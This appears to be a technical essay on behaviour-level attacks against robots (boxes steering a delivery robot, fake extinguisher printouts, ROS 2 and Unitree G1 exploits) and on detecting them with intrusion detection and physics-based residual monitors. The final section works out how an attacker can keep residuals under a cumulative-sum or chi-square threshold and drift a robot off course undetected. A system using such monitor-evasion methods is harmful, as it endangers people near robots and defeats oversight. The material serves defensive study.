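# Detecting behaviour-level attacks on robots by combining cybersecurity tools with monitoring of decisions and perception

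## How a robot decides, and what a behaviour-level attack is

A behaviour-level attack makes a robot behave wrongly or harmfully by exploiting how it perceives its surroundings and chooses what to do. The attacker may break into the robot's software, but some attacks need only a few cardboard boxes or a printed photograph. People who protect computers usually rely on an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that inspects network traffic or computer activity and raises an alert on signs of an attack. An IDS can miss attacks that use only physical objects, because those objects send no network traffic. Roboticists have therefore built other monitors, which check a robot's sensor readings, the objects it recognises or the progress of its task, and some researchers combine these monitors with security tools.

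Where an attack can enter depends on how the robot turns sensor readings into movement, so it helps to follow one robot on one errand.

### From sensor reading to motor command

The example in this section is a wheeled robot that fetches medicine from a pharmacy and brings it home along the pavement. It navigates with Nav2, an open-source software package for mobile robots. *Navigation Concepts*, a page of Nav2's documentation, describes most of the stages of the robot's decision-making. The robot carries a laser scanner, a camera, encoders that count the turns of its wheels, and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Perception is the processing that turns their readings into estimates of where the robot is and what is around it.

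The position estimate has two ingredients. Odometry adds up small movements from the wheel turns and inertial readings, which gives a smooth running estimate whose errors accumulate. A global positioning method, for instance one that matches the laser scan against a stored map, corrects the accumulated error. Nav2 keeps the two apart and chains them: the robot's place on the map is the odometry estimate with the global correction applied to it. If odometry puts the robot 102 metres along the street and the current correction is minus 2 metres, every later stage works with 100 metres. (In practice the correction includes a rotation as well.)

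The robot records obstacles in a costmap, a flat grid laid over its surroundings. Each cell is free, occupied or unknown, or carries an extra cost because it lies close to an obstacle. The costmap doesn't record what an obstacle is. To identify it, the robot needs an object detector, usually a neural network that takes a camera image and returns labels, each with a confidence score.

A planner then searches the costmap for a path from the current position to the goal, typically the one with the lowest total value. A controller uses the path to compute, many times a second, a movement that the robot's base can make. Finally, motor control compares the commanded wheel speed with the measured speed and reduces the difference. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) groups the whole process into three layers: perception, navigation and planning, and control.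 Each layer's output is the next layer's input. This matters for security because the controller checks whether the path is drivable but not whether it still serves the errand.

The robot also has to decide when to plan, when to drive and what to do when it is stuck. Nav2 uses a behaviour tree for this. A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that the robot's software evaluates repeatedly from the root. Each condition or action returns success or failure, and an action still under way returns "running". A sequence works through its branches in order and stops at the first that has not succeeded, while a fallback tries alternatives until one succeeds or is under way. Because every evaluation starts from the root, an urgent condition can interrupt an action before it has finished (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*).

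Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes a default tree that computes a new route once a second and includes recovery actions for a robot in trouble. The robot can back up, turn on the spot, or clear the costmap in case a perception fault has filled it with obstacles that do not exist. A developer can also have it call a human operator if these actions fail. A variant in Nav2's *Navigate To Pose With Consistent Replanning And If Path Becomes Invalid* replans when the old path becomes invalid, the goal changes or ten seconds have passed. It retries the whole navigation task six times before it reports failure, so that a crowd has time to disperse or a sensor has time to recover. The designers had non-malicious problems in mind, and retrying is the right policy for those.

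On most research robots, and many commercial ones, these stages run as separate programs that exchange messages through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). Each running program is called a node and ideally has a single job, such as driving the wheel motors or reading the laser scanner. Nodes publish and receive messages on named channels called topics. Any number of nodes can publish on a topic, and every subscriber receives every message. ROS 2's *Topics* describes this scheme as anonymous because a subscriber generally processes a message without identifying its sender, though it can find out which node sent it. This anonymity lets an engineer replace the laser scanner without changing the planner. On a system without access controls, it also lets a hostile node send the planner false laser scans as easily as the scanner sends real ones, by publishing them on the right topic.

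### Deliberation

In robotics, deliberation means the functions a robot uses to choose, carry out, monitor and revise its actions to reach a goal. *Deliberation for autonomous robots*, a survey by Ingrand and Ghallab (2017), identifies five: planning, acting, monitoring, observing and learning. On the pharmacy errand, planning picks the route and the order of the steps. Acting turns a step such as "collect the bag" into movements that suit the counter the robot finds. Monitoring compares what happens with what the robot expected from the plan, and observing recognises situations and events, such as the pharmacist handing over the bag. Learning would let the robot take a quieter street next time. Observing overlaps with perception, and authors differ on where to separate them.

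Ingrand and Ghallab hold that robots need explicit deliberation when they face varied, open environments and a variety of tasks. A robot on a fixed track has little need for it. But this flexibility also creates a vulnerability, because an attacker could use boxes to steer a robot that chooses its own route, whereas boxes on a track can only stop the robot.

### Colledanchise's definition and taxonomy

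The idea that this exposure is a separate security problem comes largely from Michele Colledanchise, a roboticist at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa. *Address behaviour vulnerabilities in the next generation of autonomous robots* (Colledanchise, 2021), a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, warned of a new type of cybersecurity issue that involves manipulating a robot's behaviour. In an extended preprint under the same title, Colledanchise defines "behaviour threats" as threats that exploit weaknesses intrinsic to a robot's deliberation and perception to trick it into tasks that harm the robot or the people around it. He distinguishes them from the familiar hardware threats, such as a repairer who installs a hidden backdoor on the camera, and from software threats, such as malware that spreads from robot to robot. He writes that behaviour threats compromise deliberation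 while "leaving intact the hardware and software".

Colledanchise first sorts threats by the robot's role. In threats *to* robots, the robot is the target. People have already beaten robots in public places, covered them with tarps and, in one case, decapitated one. He notes that such vandalism is easy to detect because the robot can't continue its task, but he expects later attacks to target the robot's intelligence and be harder to spot. In threats *through* robots, an attacker uses a robot to carry a weapon or a device that records wireless traffic into a place the attacker can't enter, such as a hospital or an office. In accidental threats, someone unknowingly causes dangerous behaviour through a bug or a misspelled request. Colledanchise thinks these will be the most frequent because robots will have more inexperienced users than attackers. This forecast is plausible, but he gives no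 incident counts to support it.

A separate division, by intention and by the means used, gives four categories of attack.

| Category | Example from Colledanchise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional physical | Criminals place boxes in the way of a delivery robot | The robot detours into an alley, where they steal it |
| Unintentional physical | Airsoft players exercise in an abandoned building while a police drone searches it | The drone fires its Taser at a woman with a toy rifle |
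| Intentional programming | A nurse teaches a care robot, by demonstration, a painful way to lift patients | The robot learns a lift that hurts them |
| Unintentional programming | A woman in Kansas tells her autonomous car to take her father to Manhattan, meaning the Kansas town | The car drives him to New York |

The examples are invented, but Colledanchise ties some to real events. For instance, police in Sweden made the same mistake as the drone when they shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

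Some attacks in the taxonomy do not seem to fit the definition. Colledanchise says that intentional programming attacks involve "the manipulation or exploitation of the robot's code", but it is hard to see how an attacker could manipulate code and leave the software intact. In another of his physical attacks, a criminal glues a bomb to a warehouse robot so that the red low-battery light sets it off. As he points out, the robot never does anything wrong. For detection, it makes more sense to define a behaviour-level attack as one that causes harmful or wrong behaviour through the robot's perception or deliberation, whether or not the attacker also broke into anything. This definition excludes the warehouse bomb but includes an intruder who feeds the planner false obstacles.

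### Boxes in the road and a picture on the wall

Two of his cases are worth telling in full, because they go wrong at different points of the chain.

In the first, a domestic robot goes to a pharmacy to fetch drugs for the person it assists. As it returns, a couple of criminals put cardboard boxes in front of it, and the robot changes its route. They keep blocking each new route with the boxes until the robot has to pass through an alley, where they steal it undisturbed.

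The delivery robot described earlier would respond to this one second at a time. Say it has three ways home: 300 metres by the main street, 350 by a side street and 400 through the alley. It sets off along the main street. The laser scanner measures the boxes accurately, the costmap correctly marks their cells as occupied, and the planner returns the shortest remaining path, the side street. More boxes there leave only the alley. Clearing the costmap does not help, because the scanner detects the boxes again on its next sweep. Every component has worked correctly, and the position estimate was right throughout. The only thing wrong is the pattern of obstacles, which all push the robot the same way.

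Colledanchise concludes that the attack is hard to detect algorithmically because it exploits no hardware or software vulnerability. That seems too strong, and later in the preprint he sketches a simple monitor that might catch it. The attack also has practical limits that he does not discuss. The boxes have to span the whole passable width, and if the thieves clear the main street while the robot can still scan it, the robot may well go back there when it next replans.

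In the second case, a surveillance robot patrols a building and checks, among other things, that the fire extinguishers are in place. An arsonist replaces them with printed pictures of fire extinguishers and then sets the building on fire. To show that this could work, Colledanchise gave an image of such a printout to Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returned "fire extinguisher" as its top label, with 94% confidence.

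Here perception itself fails. The camera works and captures the wall accurately, but the robot records an extinguisher that does not exist. Its plan to move on to the next corridor is sensible given that record. The 94% is the detector's score for how well the image fits the label, not the probability that a real extinguisher is there. A photograph of an extinguisher and a photograph of a printout of one can look nearly the same, so a system that labels single images has little information to distinguish them. A depth sensor would provide more, because the printout is flat.

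The demonstration is limited evidence. Colledanchise reports one set of scores from one service and no trials at different distances, at different angles or in different lighting. For the boxes, he shows a staged photograph and says that he used state-of-the-art navigation tools, but doesn't report how many attempts he made. Image recognition has also changed considerably since 2021, so the 94% figure may not apply to current systems. Both cases show that the attack is possible in principle, but not how often it would succeed against a given robot.

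### Three routes to the same behaviour

The alley theft could be carried out in at least three ways. An attacker could break into the robot's computer and publish false laser scans that show the main street and the side street as blocked. Nav2 lets an operator mark keep-out zones on the map, so a dishonest employee with a legitimate account could draw them across both streets without breaking into anything. The thieves could also block the streets with cardboard boxes. In all three cases, the planner gets a costmap with two closed streets, and the motors receive much the same commands.

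What differs is what the attacker touches, and therefore where traces may remain.

*Breaking into the software* means changing programs, messages or settings without permission. In a well-known 2015 case, hackers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while someone was driving it. Neupane and colleagues trace the weakness to one of the car's control units, which did not check where its code came from. This allowed the hackers to reprogram a chip and send instructions to the steering and brakes, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

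*Misusing legitimate access* means using only actions that the system permits. The nurse who demonstrates a painful lift, for example, is an authorised trainer. In another of Colledanchise's examples, a criminal uses a bot to order 1,000 pizzas from 50 automated pizzerias, all for addresses near a hospital, and the delivery vehicles block the ambulances. Each order is valid and each vehicle drives correctly, so nothing is wrong with any single robot.

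Some attacks *change only the physical surroundings* and leave the software, accounts and network untouched. Attacks that use boxes or printouts are examples, as is a 2020 experiment described by Neupane and colleagues. Researchers subtly altered a roadside speed-limit sign, the camera system in Tesla cars misread it, and the cars sped up by 50 miles per hour.

Far more people can use this last route than the other two. Colledanchise stresses that it takes no knowledge of cybersecurity. In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Anderson and Shumailov note that security engineers have mostly thought about users, whom they start by authenticating, but a robot on a street deals with the public and cannot authenticate every driver and pedestrian. People have already obstructed self-driving cars and smeared sauce over the sensors of security robots. Anderson and Shumailov imagine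 student pranksters chalking signs on the road or setting up cardboard policemen, and say serious protesters might simply walk in front of robot vehicles to stop them. Anyone who can place a box near a robot can change its costmap, even if a password keeps them out of its settings.

Real attacks may combine the routes. A thief could steal an employee's login to learn the robot's schedule, then use boxes to carry out the rest of the attack. The computer records would contain one odd login and the sensor records would contain one odd journey, neither very alarming alone. Colledanchise therefore calls for countermeasures that combine cybersecurity with the robot's own deliberation tools. His preprint lists kinds of monitor that might detect an attack and ways a robot might respond, but it places intrusion detection outside its scope, does not specify how to connect a security alert to a monitor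 of the robot's behaviour, and does not test a detector on any of its examples.

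## What conventional intrusion detection sees in a robot and what it misses

*ROSpace* (Puccetti, Nardi and colleagues, 2024) divides an intrusion detection system (IDS) into a monitor, which collects data from a running system, and a detector, which analyses the data to separate legitimate behaviour from malicious. The detector can analyse only what the monitor collects. An IDS could therefore notice a street blocked with boxes only if the monitor collected data that showed the blockage and the detector could recognise the blockage from that data.

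### Where the data come from and what triggers an alert

A network IDS collects packets, usually at a switch or router. It can record who sends to whom, how much and how often, and also the contents if they aren't encrypted. A host IDS runs on the robot's own computer and records things like running programs, memory use, disk activity and open connections. Each partly fills the other's gaps. For instance, nodes on the same computer can exchange messages without using the network, so a network IDS doesn't record them.

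Both kinds can use any of three methods to decide when to raise an alert.

Signature matching raises an alert when packets, files or program activity match the description of a known attack. In a SYN flood, for example, an attacker requests thousands of connections and completes none, so the target wastes memory on each one. A rule that counts half-finished connections will catch this. Puccetti and colleagues say that most commercial detectors rely on static rules. The weakness of such rules is that somebody has to know about an attack before they can write a rule for it.

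Anomaly detection starts from normal activity instead. Its input is a set of measurements, called features, such as packets per second or free memory. A model learns which values usually occur together, then scores new data for how unusual they are, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers the alert. This can catch an attack that nobody has described yet. But it works only on the assumption, which Puccetti and colleagues state openly, that attacks produce observable anomalies in the features. (Many researchers instead use supervised learning, in which the model also gets examples of attacks with labels. Such a detector learns what particular attacks look like, so it has something in common with signature matching.)

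In specification checking, an engineer writes rules for what the system may do, and any breach triggers an alert. This requires no training or examples of attacks. The rules typically apply to the robot's messages and its list of running nodes. One rule might permit only one node to publish laser scans, and another might cap the commanded speed at 1.5 metres per second. Attacks that break none of the rules go undetected. Soriano-Salvador, Martín-Rico and Guardiola Múzquiz (2024) mention two such tools for ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2, in *Implementing a Robot Intrusion Prevention System (RIPS) for ROS 2*. ROSRV enforces safety properties and access rules while the robot runs, and ROSMonitoring intercepts messages on the topics the rules concern.

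### What ROS 2 security guarantees

ROS 2 also has protections that can keep an intruder out in the first place. They come from the Data Distribution Service (DDS), the messaging standard on which ROS 2 normally runs, and Soriano-Salvador and colleagues describe four of them:

- Authentication gives each node a pair of cryptographic keys and a certificate, which a trusted authority has signed.
- Encryption hides the contents of messages from anyone who lacks the topic's key.
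- Message authentication adds a short code, computed from the message and a secret key, with which the receiver can check that nobody altered the message on the way.
- Access control gives each node a signed file that lists the topics on which it may publish or subscribe.

ROS 2 leaves all of this off by default. Even after a developer turns it on, ROS 2 enforces it only if the developer also chooses strict mode, which prevents nodes with missing or incorrect security files from running. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues add that developers often neglect security altogether. An open messaging layer can be a serious weakness. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a fellow researcher attacked the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They used its DDS layer, without authenticating, to run their own code with full control of the system.

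Properly configured message authentication lets a receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but not whether its contents are true. Suppose an attacker points a laser at the delivery robot's scanner and makes it measure an obstacle 0.8 metres ahead on an empty pavement. The scanner's node writes 0.8 into a message, computes the authentication code with its genuine key and sends it. The planner's node checks the code, finds that it matches and accepts the scan. The check doesn't detect the attack because the measurement was already false when the scanner's node computed the code.

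Encryption also hides data from the defender. A network IDS without the keys can record the size, timing and addresses of packets but not the readings inside them. A monitor that needs the contents has to run on the robot or join the topic as an authorised subscriber.

### Three attacks on the delivery robot

In the earlier example, a delivery robot has three routes home, and thieves want it to take the alley. We assume its owner has a network IDS on the Wi-Fi, a host IDS on the robot's computer and a program that records which ROS 2 nodes publish on which topics.

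In the first attack, the thieves connect a laptop to the robot's Wi-Fi and start a node that publishes false laser scans that show the main street and the side street as blocked. The network IDS records packets from an unfamiliar address and extra traffic on the scan topic. The program that watches ROS 2 counts two publishers, which breaks the rule of one publisher per scan topic. A signature may match, depending on the tools the thieves used, and an anomaly detector could flag the unusual traffic. If the owner enforces authentication, the attack fails earlier, because the other nodes reject a node without a valid certificate.

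For the second attack, the thieves exploit a flaw in the planner's program and take it over. The break-in may leave evidence, such as a packet that matches a known exploit, a changed file or a new process. Afterwards there is much less evidence, because the planner still has its certificate and publishes the same type of message on the same topic, from the same address, about once a second. Only the route is different. The attacker in *Towards a Privacy-preserving Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection in Data Distribution Services* (2021) similarly starts with access to the program of a legitimate publisher or subscriber. The detector there is fast because it uses metadata about the traffic instead of analysing each packet. It could detect the hijacked program flooding a topic, but the metadata would show little sign of a harmful route of ordinary size sent at the ordinary rate.

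Access control limits the damage here, though. If the thieves had taken over the camera's node, they could have sent false images but not wheel commands. A specification that covers message contents would also stop a command to drive at 5 metres per second, but it would stop a drive to the alley at walking pace only if it included a rule about the alley.

In the third attack, the thieves put boxes across the main street. It is worth going through what the tools record at each step.

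1. The scanner's light returns from the boxes sooner than it would from the empty street. The scanner's node publishes a scan with the usual number of distances, some of them shorter than before. The packets have the same size, timing and sender.
2. The costmap marks the cells as occupied. This happens in a program that was already running and involves no new connection or file.
3. The planner computes a route, as it does every second anyway. The new route is longer, so the message that carries it may be larger, and the search may take a little more processor time.
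4. The controller sends wheel commands within the usual limits, and the robot turns into the side street.

The same thing happens when the thieves block the side street with boxes. The boxes change the measured distances and lengthen the route, but roadworks would do the same, and nothing in the records points to an attacker. No signature matches, because there is no malicious packet or program. The anomaly detector was trained on ordinary errands, which include many detours, so lowering its threshold enough to flag this one would make it flag every parked van too. The specification is met throughout, since the scan topic has one publisher, the certificates are valid and the speeds are permitted. Even a tool that reads the scans finds only correct measurements of real boxes.

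Tools built for office networks fit robots poorly. Vuong (2017), in a thesis on detecting attacks against a small robotic vehicle, criticises conventional systems for ignoring mobility, energy consumption and other physical aspects. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues think conventional tools may well stop low-level attacks on communication but can't inspect a robot's messages thoroughly. The boxes are a harder case than either criticism suggests, because even a thorough inspection of each message would find nothing wrong.

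### Detection experiments on ROS systems

Several groups have recorded attacks on systems that run ROS and trained detectors on the recordings. For *ROSIDS23*, Değirmenci, Kırca and colleagues (2023) used a laboratory cell in which a robot arm inspects car bodies under ROS 1. A switch copied every packet to a logging computer while an attacker's computer ran four attacks, each for nine one-minute periods within an hour. In an unauthorised publish attack, an unknown node sends malicious messages, and in an unauthorised subscribe attack it listens in. A subscriber flood exhausts the system with subscriptions from fake identities, and the last attack is a general denial of service. The dataset has 62,511 normal records and 74,170 attack records, but only 7,817 of the attack records come from unauthorised publishing, the attack most like the one from the thieves' laptop. Değirmenci and colleagues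 note that their unauthorised publish attack sends so many messages that it can act like a denial of service, which probably makes it easier to detect than an intruder who sends only a few.

ROSPaCe, a dataset by Puccetti and colleagues, combines network, operating-system and ROS 2 data from a tram camera system that recognises people and objects and works out how full the carriage is. For each of six attacks, a script repeated a cycle of 30 seconds of normal operation, an attack of up to a minute and a ten-second pause for recovery, with 400 rounds planned. According to the published paper, the dataset has 452 features from network packets, 25 from the operating system and five from ROS 2, such as the number of publishers on a topic. Four days of recording produced 30 million data points, about 78% of them during attacks.

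Puccetti and colleagues first shuffled the data points and divided them into a training set and a test set. Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that needs no labels, reached 87.5% accuracy, and XGBoost, a supervised method, reached 99.6%. A detector that called everything an attack would score about 78%. Shuffling also puts data points from the same run of an attack into both sets, so XGBoost may have learned to recognise particular runs. The paper reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for Isolation Forest, but its formula gives the share of alarms that were false. The other figures imply that Isolation Forest flagged about a fifth of the attack-free data points.

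In the second, more informative test, Puccetti and colleagues kept each run whole and aimed for at most one false alarm per 10,000 attack-free data points. They counted the runs in which XGBoost raised at least one correct alarm.

| Attack | Runs caught | Average delay, in runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of connection requests | 65 of 105 | 13.08 s |
| Scan to identify the operating system | 160 of 162 | 6.74 s |
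| General network flood | 8 of 8 | 0.18 s |
| Malformed messages that crash ROS 2 nodes | 3 of 40 | 0.05 s |
| Query that lists running ROS 2 nodes | 5 of 78 | 5.63 s |
| Redirection of a ROS 2 node to a malicious server | 2 of 78 | 20.10 s |

XGBoost caught only 10 of the 196 runs of attacks specific to ROS 2. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that these attacks are short and leave little data because they make nodes fail, sometimes including the monitors. That fits the crashes and redirections, which left an average of 51 and 24 data points per run respectively, but not the query that lists nodes. Runs of that query averaged 1,907 data points, more than the 1,377 of the operating-system scan, which XGBoost caught almost every time. Their other suggestion, that the effects of ROS 2 attacks vary from run to run, seems more likely for the query.

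Labelled recordings of attacks on robots are scarce, and Boone and Afghah (2025) tried to do without them in *Securing Swarms*. They trained a model on labelled network traffic from an industrial testbed that monitors a water tank, then transferred what it learned to the ROSPaCe dataset without using that dataset's labels. Two neural networks, one per dataset, turn sequences of 25 records into comparable lists of numbers. A classifier learns to separate attacks from normal activity in the water-tank data. Another network learns to predict which dataset a sequence came from, and the first two are trained to make that prediction fail, so that they keep mainly what the two systems have in common. A clustering step then splits the sequences into two groups, normal and attack.

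The transfer method gave 99.0% accuracy on the water tank and 87.9% on ROSPaCe. Two simpler detectors trained only on ROSPaCe's attack-free data did better on that dataset, with 88.8% and 94.7%. The 94.7% is suspicious because that detector missed no attacks and exactly the same share of its alarms were correct, as would happen if it flagged practically everything in a test set that consists almost entirely of attacks. About one in nine of the transfer method's alarms on ROSPaCe was false. The method also depended on labels a little more than its description suggests, because Boone and Afghah used a reduced version of ROSPaCe whose makers had used the labels to help choose half of its 60 features.

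Boone and Afghah also cite a comparison in which a supervised detector reached 97% accuracy and an unsupervised one reached 64%. It comes from a paper on ground vehicles that run ROS 2, which Da Silva, Santoso and Zheng presented at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2025. By Boone and Afghah's account, the experiment simulated denial of service by flooding a ROS 2 topic with messages and tested four neural networks. A multilayer perceptron, a basic type of network, scored 97% after training with labels, while a variational autoencoder, the only one of the four trained without labels, scored 64%. These two results cover only one unsupervised design and one kind of attack. They don't show how well either network would detect an unfamiliar attack, and detecting such attacks is the main reason to want an unsupervised detector.

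High scores in this field date back to at least 2023, when Santoso and another colleague, Anthony Finn, reported 99% accuracy in detecting man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly sits between two communicating parties. According to SecurityWeek, they tested the detector on a US Army ground vehicle.

None of the three datasets contains a physical attack on perception or planning. The water-tank data do not involve a robot. In ROSIDS23, an unauthorised node could in principle publish false sensor readings, but the features describe packet sizes, timings and connection details, not the content of the readings. The omission is most striking in ROSPaCe, where the system under attack consists of cameras and object recognition, yet all six attacks arrive over the network and none involves, for example, holding a printed picture in front of a camera. The topic-flooding experiment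 and the man-in-the-middle test also concern communication. *A Data-Driven Cyber-Physical System Using Deep-Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer, with false-data injection on a ground vehicle that runs ROS, but the attacker still had to reach the software to inject the data. *Detecting Robotic Cyber Attacks in Robot Operating System Networks* (2025) compared fifteen learned detectors, but it has the same gap because it used ROSIDS23.

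None of these experiments tested conventional detectors on boxes or printouts, so these accuracy figures don't show whether the detectors would catch them. The argument that they would miss them rests on what the tools record. That argument is strong for the boxes, but an experiment would be better evidence.

### The Unitree G1 and the case for conventional tools

Robot owners still need conventional security, even if they also monitor behaviour. On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, who had earlier broken into the Go2, disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the same company. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report, describes the flaws. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots and says they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

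The first attack, catalogued as CVE-2026-76639, starts from a nearby network. A component called chat_go fails to confine file operations to the proper folder, which lets an attacker reach a tool that runs commands with root privileges. These privileges give unrestricted control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker.

An attack using the second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. The robot accepted an initial request from a device it had never paired with, but further steps required a secret key. Unitree's cloud service supplied the key without checking that the robot belonged to the requesting account. Laflamme used the key to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. He then used the first flaw to obtain the data he needed to overflow a memory buffer in the Bluetooth software and run code as root. He also showed that one hijacked robot could attack another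 over Bluetooth without human help, although he tested this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree closed the hole in its cloud service in July. It is less clear whether the robots themselves have been fixed. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* reports that the company has released initial updates. But SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* says that, at the time of disclosure, nobody had publicly verified a firmware version with the fixes. Хакер also found it unclear in early September whether owners could get the fixes.

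An attacker with root access to the computer that runs any monitor of a robot's behaviour can stop the monitor, change its settings or feed it fake sensor readings. Monitors of perception and planning therefore need conventional security to protect the computer they run on, or at least a separate computer that the attacker can't easily reach.

The G1 attacks also differ from the boxes by leaving conventional traces. A host IDS could look for files written outside their proper folder, an unexpected root process or a switch to an unknown Wi-Fi network. It would have to send its alert to another machine quickly, because an intruder with root access can delete the local records. A network IDS on the owner's Wi-Fi would be less useful against the Bluetooth attack, because it doesn't receive Bluetooth traffic and can't monitor the robot once the robot joins the attacker's network. No one has reported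 testing an IDS against either attack, so its reliability against them is unknown.

Some problems show up only in network traffic. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes a 2025 audit of the G1, in which a team led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator. A robot can do this while walking, seeing and planning normally, so a behaviour monitor would not detect it. A network IDS could detect the regular connections to an unfamiliar address.

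Conventional protections are also more mature. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) rates defences for four-legged robots on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Protections for communication scored 7 to 9, so they are in or near field use, while defences for perception and for the human operator scored 3 to 5 and are largely experimental. The exact ratings are uncertain because much of the survey's evidence comes from cars, drones and industrial robots, but an owner can already switch on authentication and strict mode.

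## Checking sensor readings against the physics of the robot

By comparing sensor readings with how the robot should be moving, a monitor can often detect false readings that message authentication can't. If a delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second, a position reading that puts it 5 metres further along the street a second later must be wrong.

This kind of check suits attacks that interfere with a position or motion sensor from outside, without changing the robot's software. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) lists several. Counterfeit satellite signals shift the position that a GPS receiver computes. Sound at the resonant frequency of a gyroscope, which measures rotation, produces false readings that can crash a drone. Magnetic fields can disturb the wheel-speed sensors of a car's anti-lock brakes, and an altered ground surface can cause false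 readings in the optical sensor that some drones use to measure drift. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) adds a 2013 demonstration that used counterfeit GPS signals to take control of a yacht.

If the delivery robot relies on GPS, thieves with the right transmitter might be able to divert it into the alley without using boxes. They could shift its estimated position until it turns one street too early.

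### Predicting the next reading

The check needs two formulas. A motion model computes where the robot will be next from where it is now and the command its motors receive. A measurement model computes what a sensor should report from that place. Guo and colleagues write the pair like this:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ₋₁) + ζₖ₋₁

zₖ = h(xₖ) + ξₖ

Here k counts the readings, x is the robot's state (such as its position and heading), u is the command and z is the sensor reading. The function f is the motion model and h is the measurement model. For a laser scanner, h might turn a position on the map into the distance to a known wall. The last term in each line is noise, with ζ covering disturbances such as uneven paving and ξ covering the sensor's inaccuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that engineers need such a model anyway to design the robot's controller, so using it for security adds little modelling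 work.

The residual is the difference between what the sensor reports and what the model predicts:

rₖ = zₖ − h(x̂ₖ)

where x̂ₖ is the predicted state. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate puts it 100.00 metres along the street, its command is 1 metre per second, and readings arrive ten times a second. The model predicts 100.10 metres for the next reading. If the position sensor reports 100.13, the residual is 0.03 metres, which is probably noise. If it reports 100.60, the residual is 0.50 metres, and the robot has no way to have covered that distance in a tenth of a second.

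The robot also corrects its estimate by adding a share of the residual to the prediction. The share depends on how much the designers trust the sensor compared with the model. With a share of 0.2, a reading of 100.60 moves the estimate from 100.10 to 100.20. Without such corrections, small errors in the model would accumulate as they do in odometry. But a false reading also shifts the estimate, so the next prediction starts from a partly false position.

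In their review of these detectors for autonomous vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a "physical invariant" as a property that a system always obeys because its state changes according to physical laws. Engineers can derive the model from those laws or use system identification, which fits the model to recordings of the robot in normal operation.

### Deciding when a residual is too large

Noise makes nearly every residual differ from zero, so the detector needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common choice is the chi-square test, which compares the square of the residual with the size of the usual noise. For one sensor value it computes

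gₖ = rₖ² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual when there is no attack. For several values at once, the formula becomes gₖ = rₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₖ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which also records how the residuals vary together. If the noise follows a normal distribution, g follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are values. The designer can then look up the threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate.

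Say σ is 0.1 metres. The harmless residual of 0.03 metres gives 0.09, and the residual of 0.50 metres gives 25. A threshold of 6.63 produces false alarms on 1% of attack-free readings. That may sound acceptable, but at ten readings a second it means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. To get down to one an hour, the designer has to raise the threshold to about 17.5, and the test then accepts any residual up to 0.42 metres. (This assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent, which real sensors often violate.)

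The test has no memory. A residual of 0.4 metres passes, and so do a hundred in a row, although noise would almost never produce such a series. A cumulative sum adds the missing memory:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b)

The sum S starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance b has to be larger than the average size of an ordinary residual, so that in normal operation the subtractions outweigh the additions and S keeps falling back to zero. A run of larger residuals makes S climb.

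In an example without noise, b is 0.15 metres and the threshold is 0.7 metres. The estimate still moves by 0.2 of each residual. An attacker suddenly starts adding an offset of 0.5 metres to every position reading.

| Reading | Error already in the estimate | Residual | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 m | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |
| Second | 0.10 m | 0.40 m | 0.60 m |
| Third | 0.18 m | 0.32 m | 0.77 m |

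The residual shrinks because the estimate moves towards the false position. The sum still passes 0.7 metres at the third reading, 0.2 seconds after the first. With a threshold of 1 metre, there would be no alarm. The sum would peak at about 0.94 metres on the sixth reading and then fall, because by the seventh the residual is smaller than b. The estimate would settle half a metre from the true position with residuals close to zero, so a detector that misses the start of an attack may be unable to detect it later.

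The chi-square test would have caught this jump at the first reading, since 25 is well above 17.5. Cumulative sums are a little slower to detect sudden, large errors but better at detecting small errors that persist.

### How far an undetected attacker can push the robot

An attacker who knows how the detector works can send readings that keep the residual at exactly 0.15 metres, instead of causing a jump. Each reading adds 0.15 to the sum and the allowance takes 0.15 away, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never goes off. The estimate still moves by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 metres with every reading, or 0.3 metres a second at ten readings a second. The attacker has to keep increasing the false offset, from 0.15 metres at the first reading to 0.18 at the second and 0.21 at the third. If the offset points sideways, the robot steers to keep its estimated position in the middle of the pavement.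 After ten seconds, its real position is 3 metres from the middle, probably in the road.

Against the chi-square test with its threshold of 17.5, the same attacker could hold the residual at almost 0.42 metres and shift the estimate by about 0.84 metres a second, nearly three times as fast. A memoryless test has to accept the largest residual that noise occasionally produces, and an attacker can produce one that large every time. A cumulative sum accepts large residuals only briefly, so in the long run the attacker has to keep the residual at or below b.

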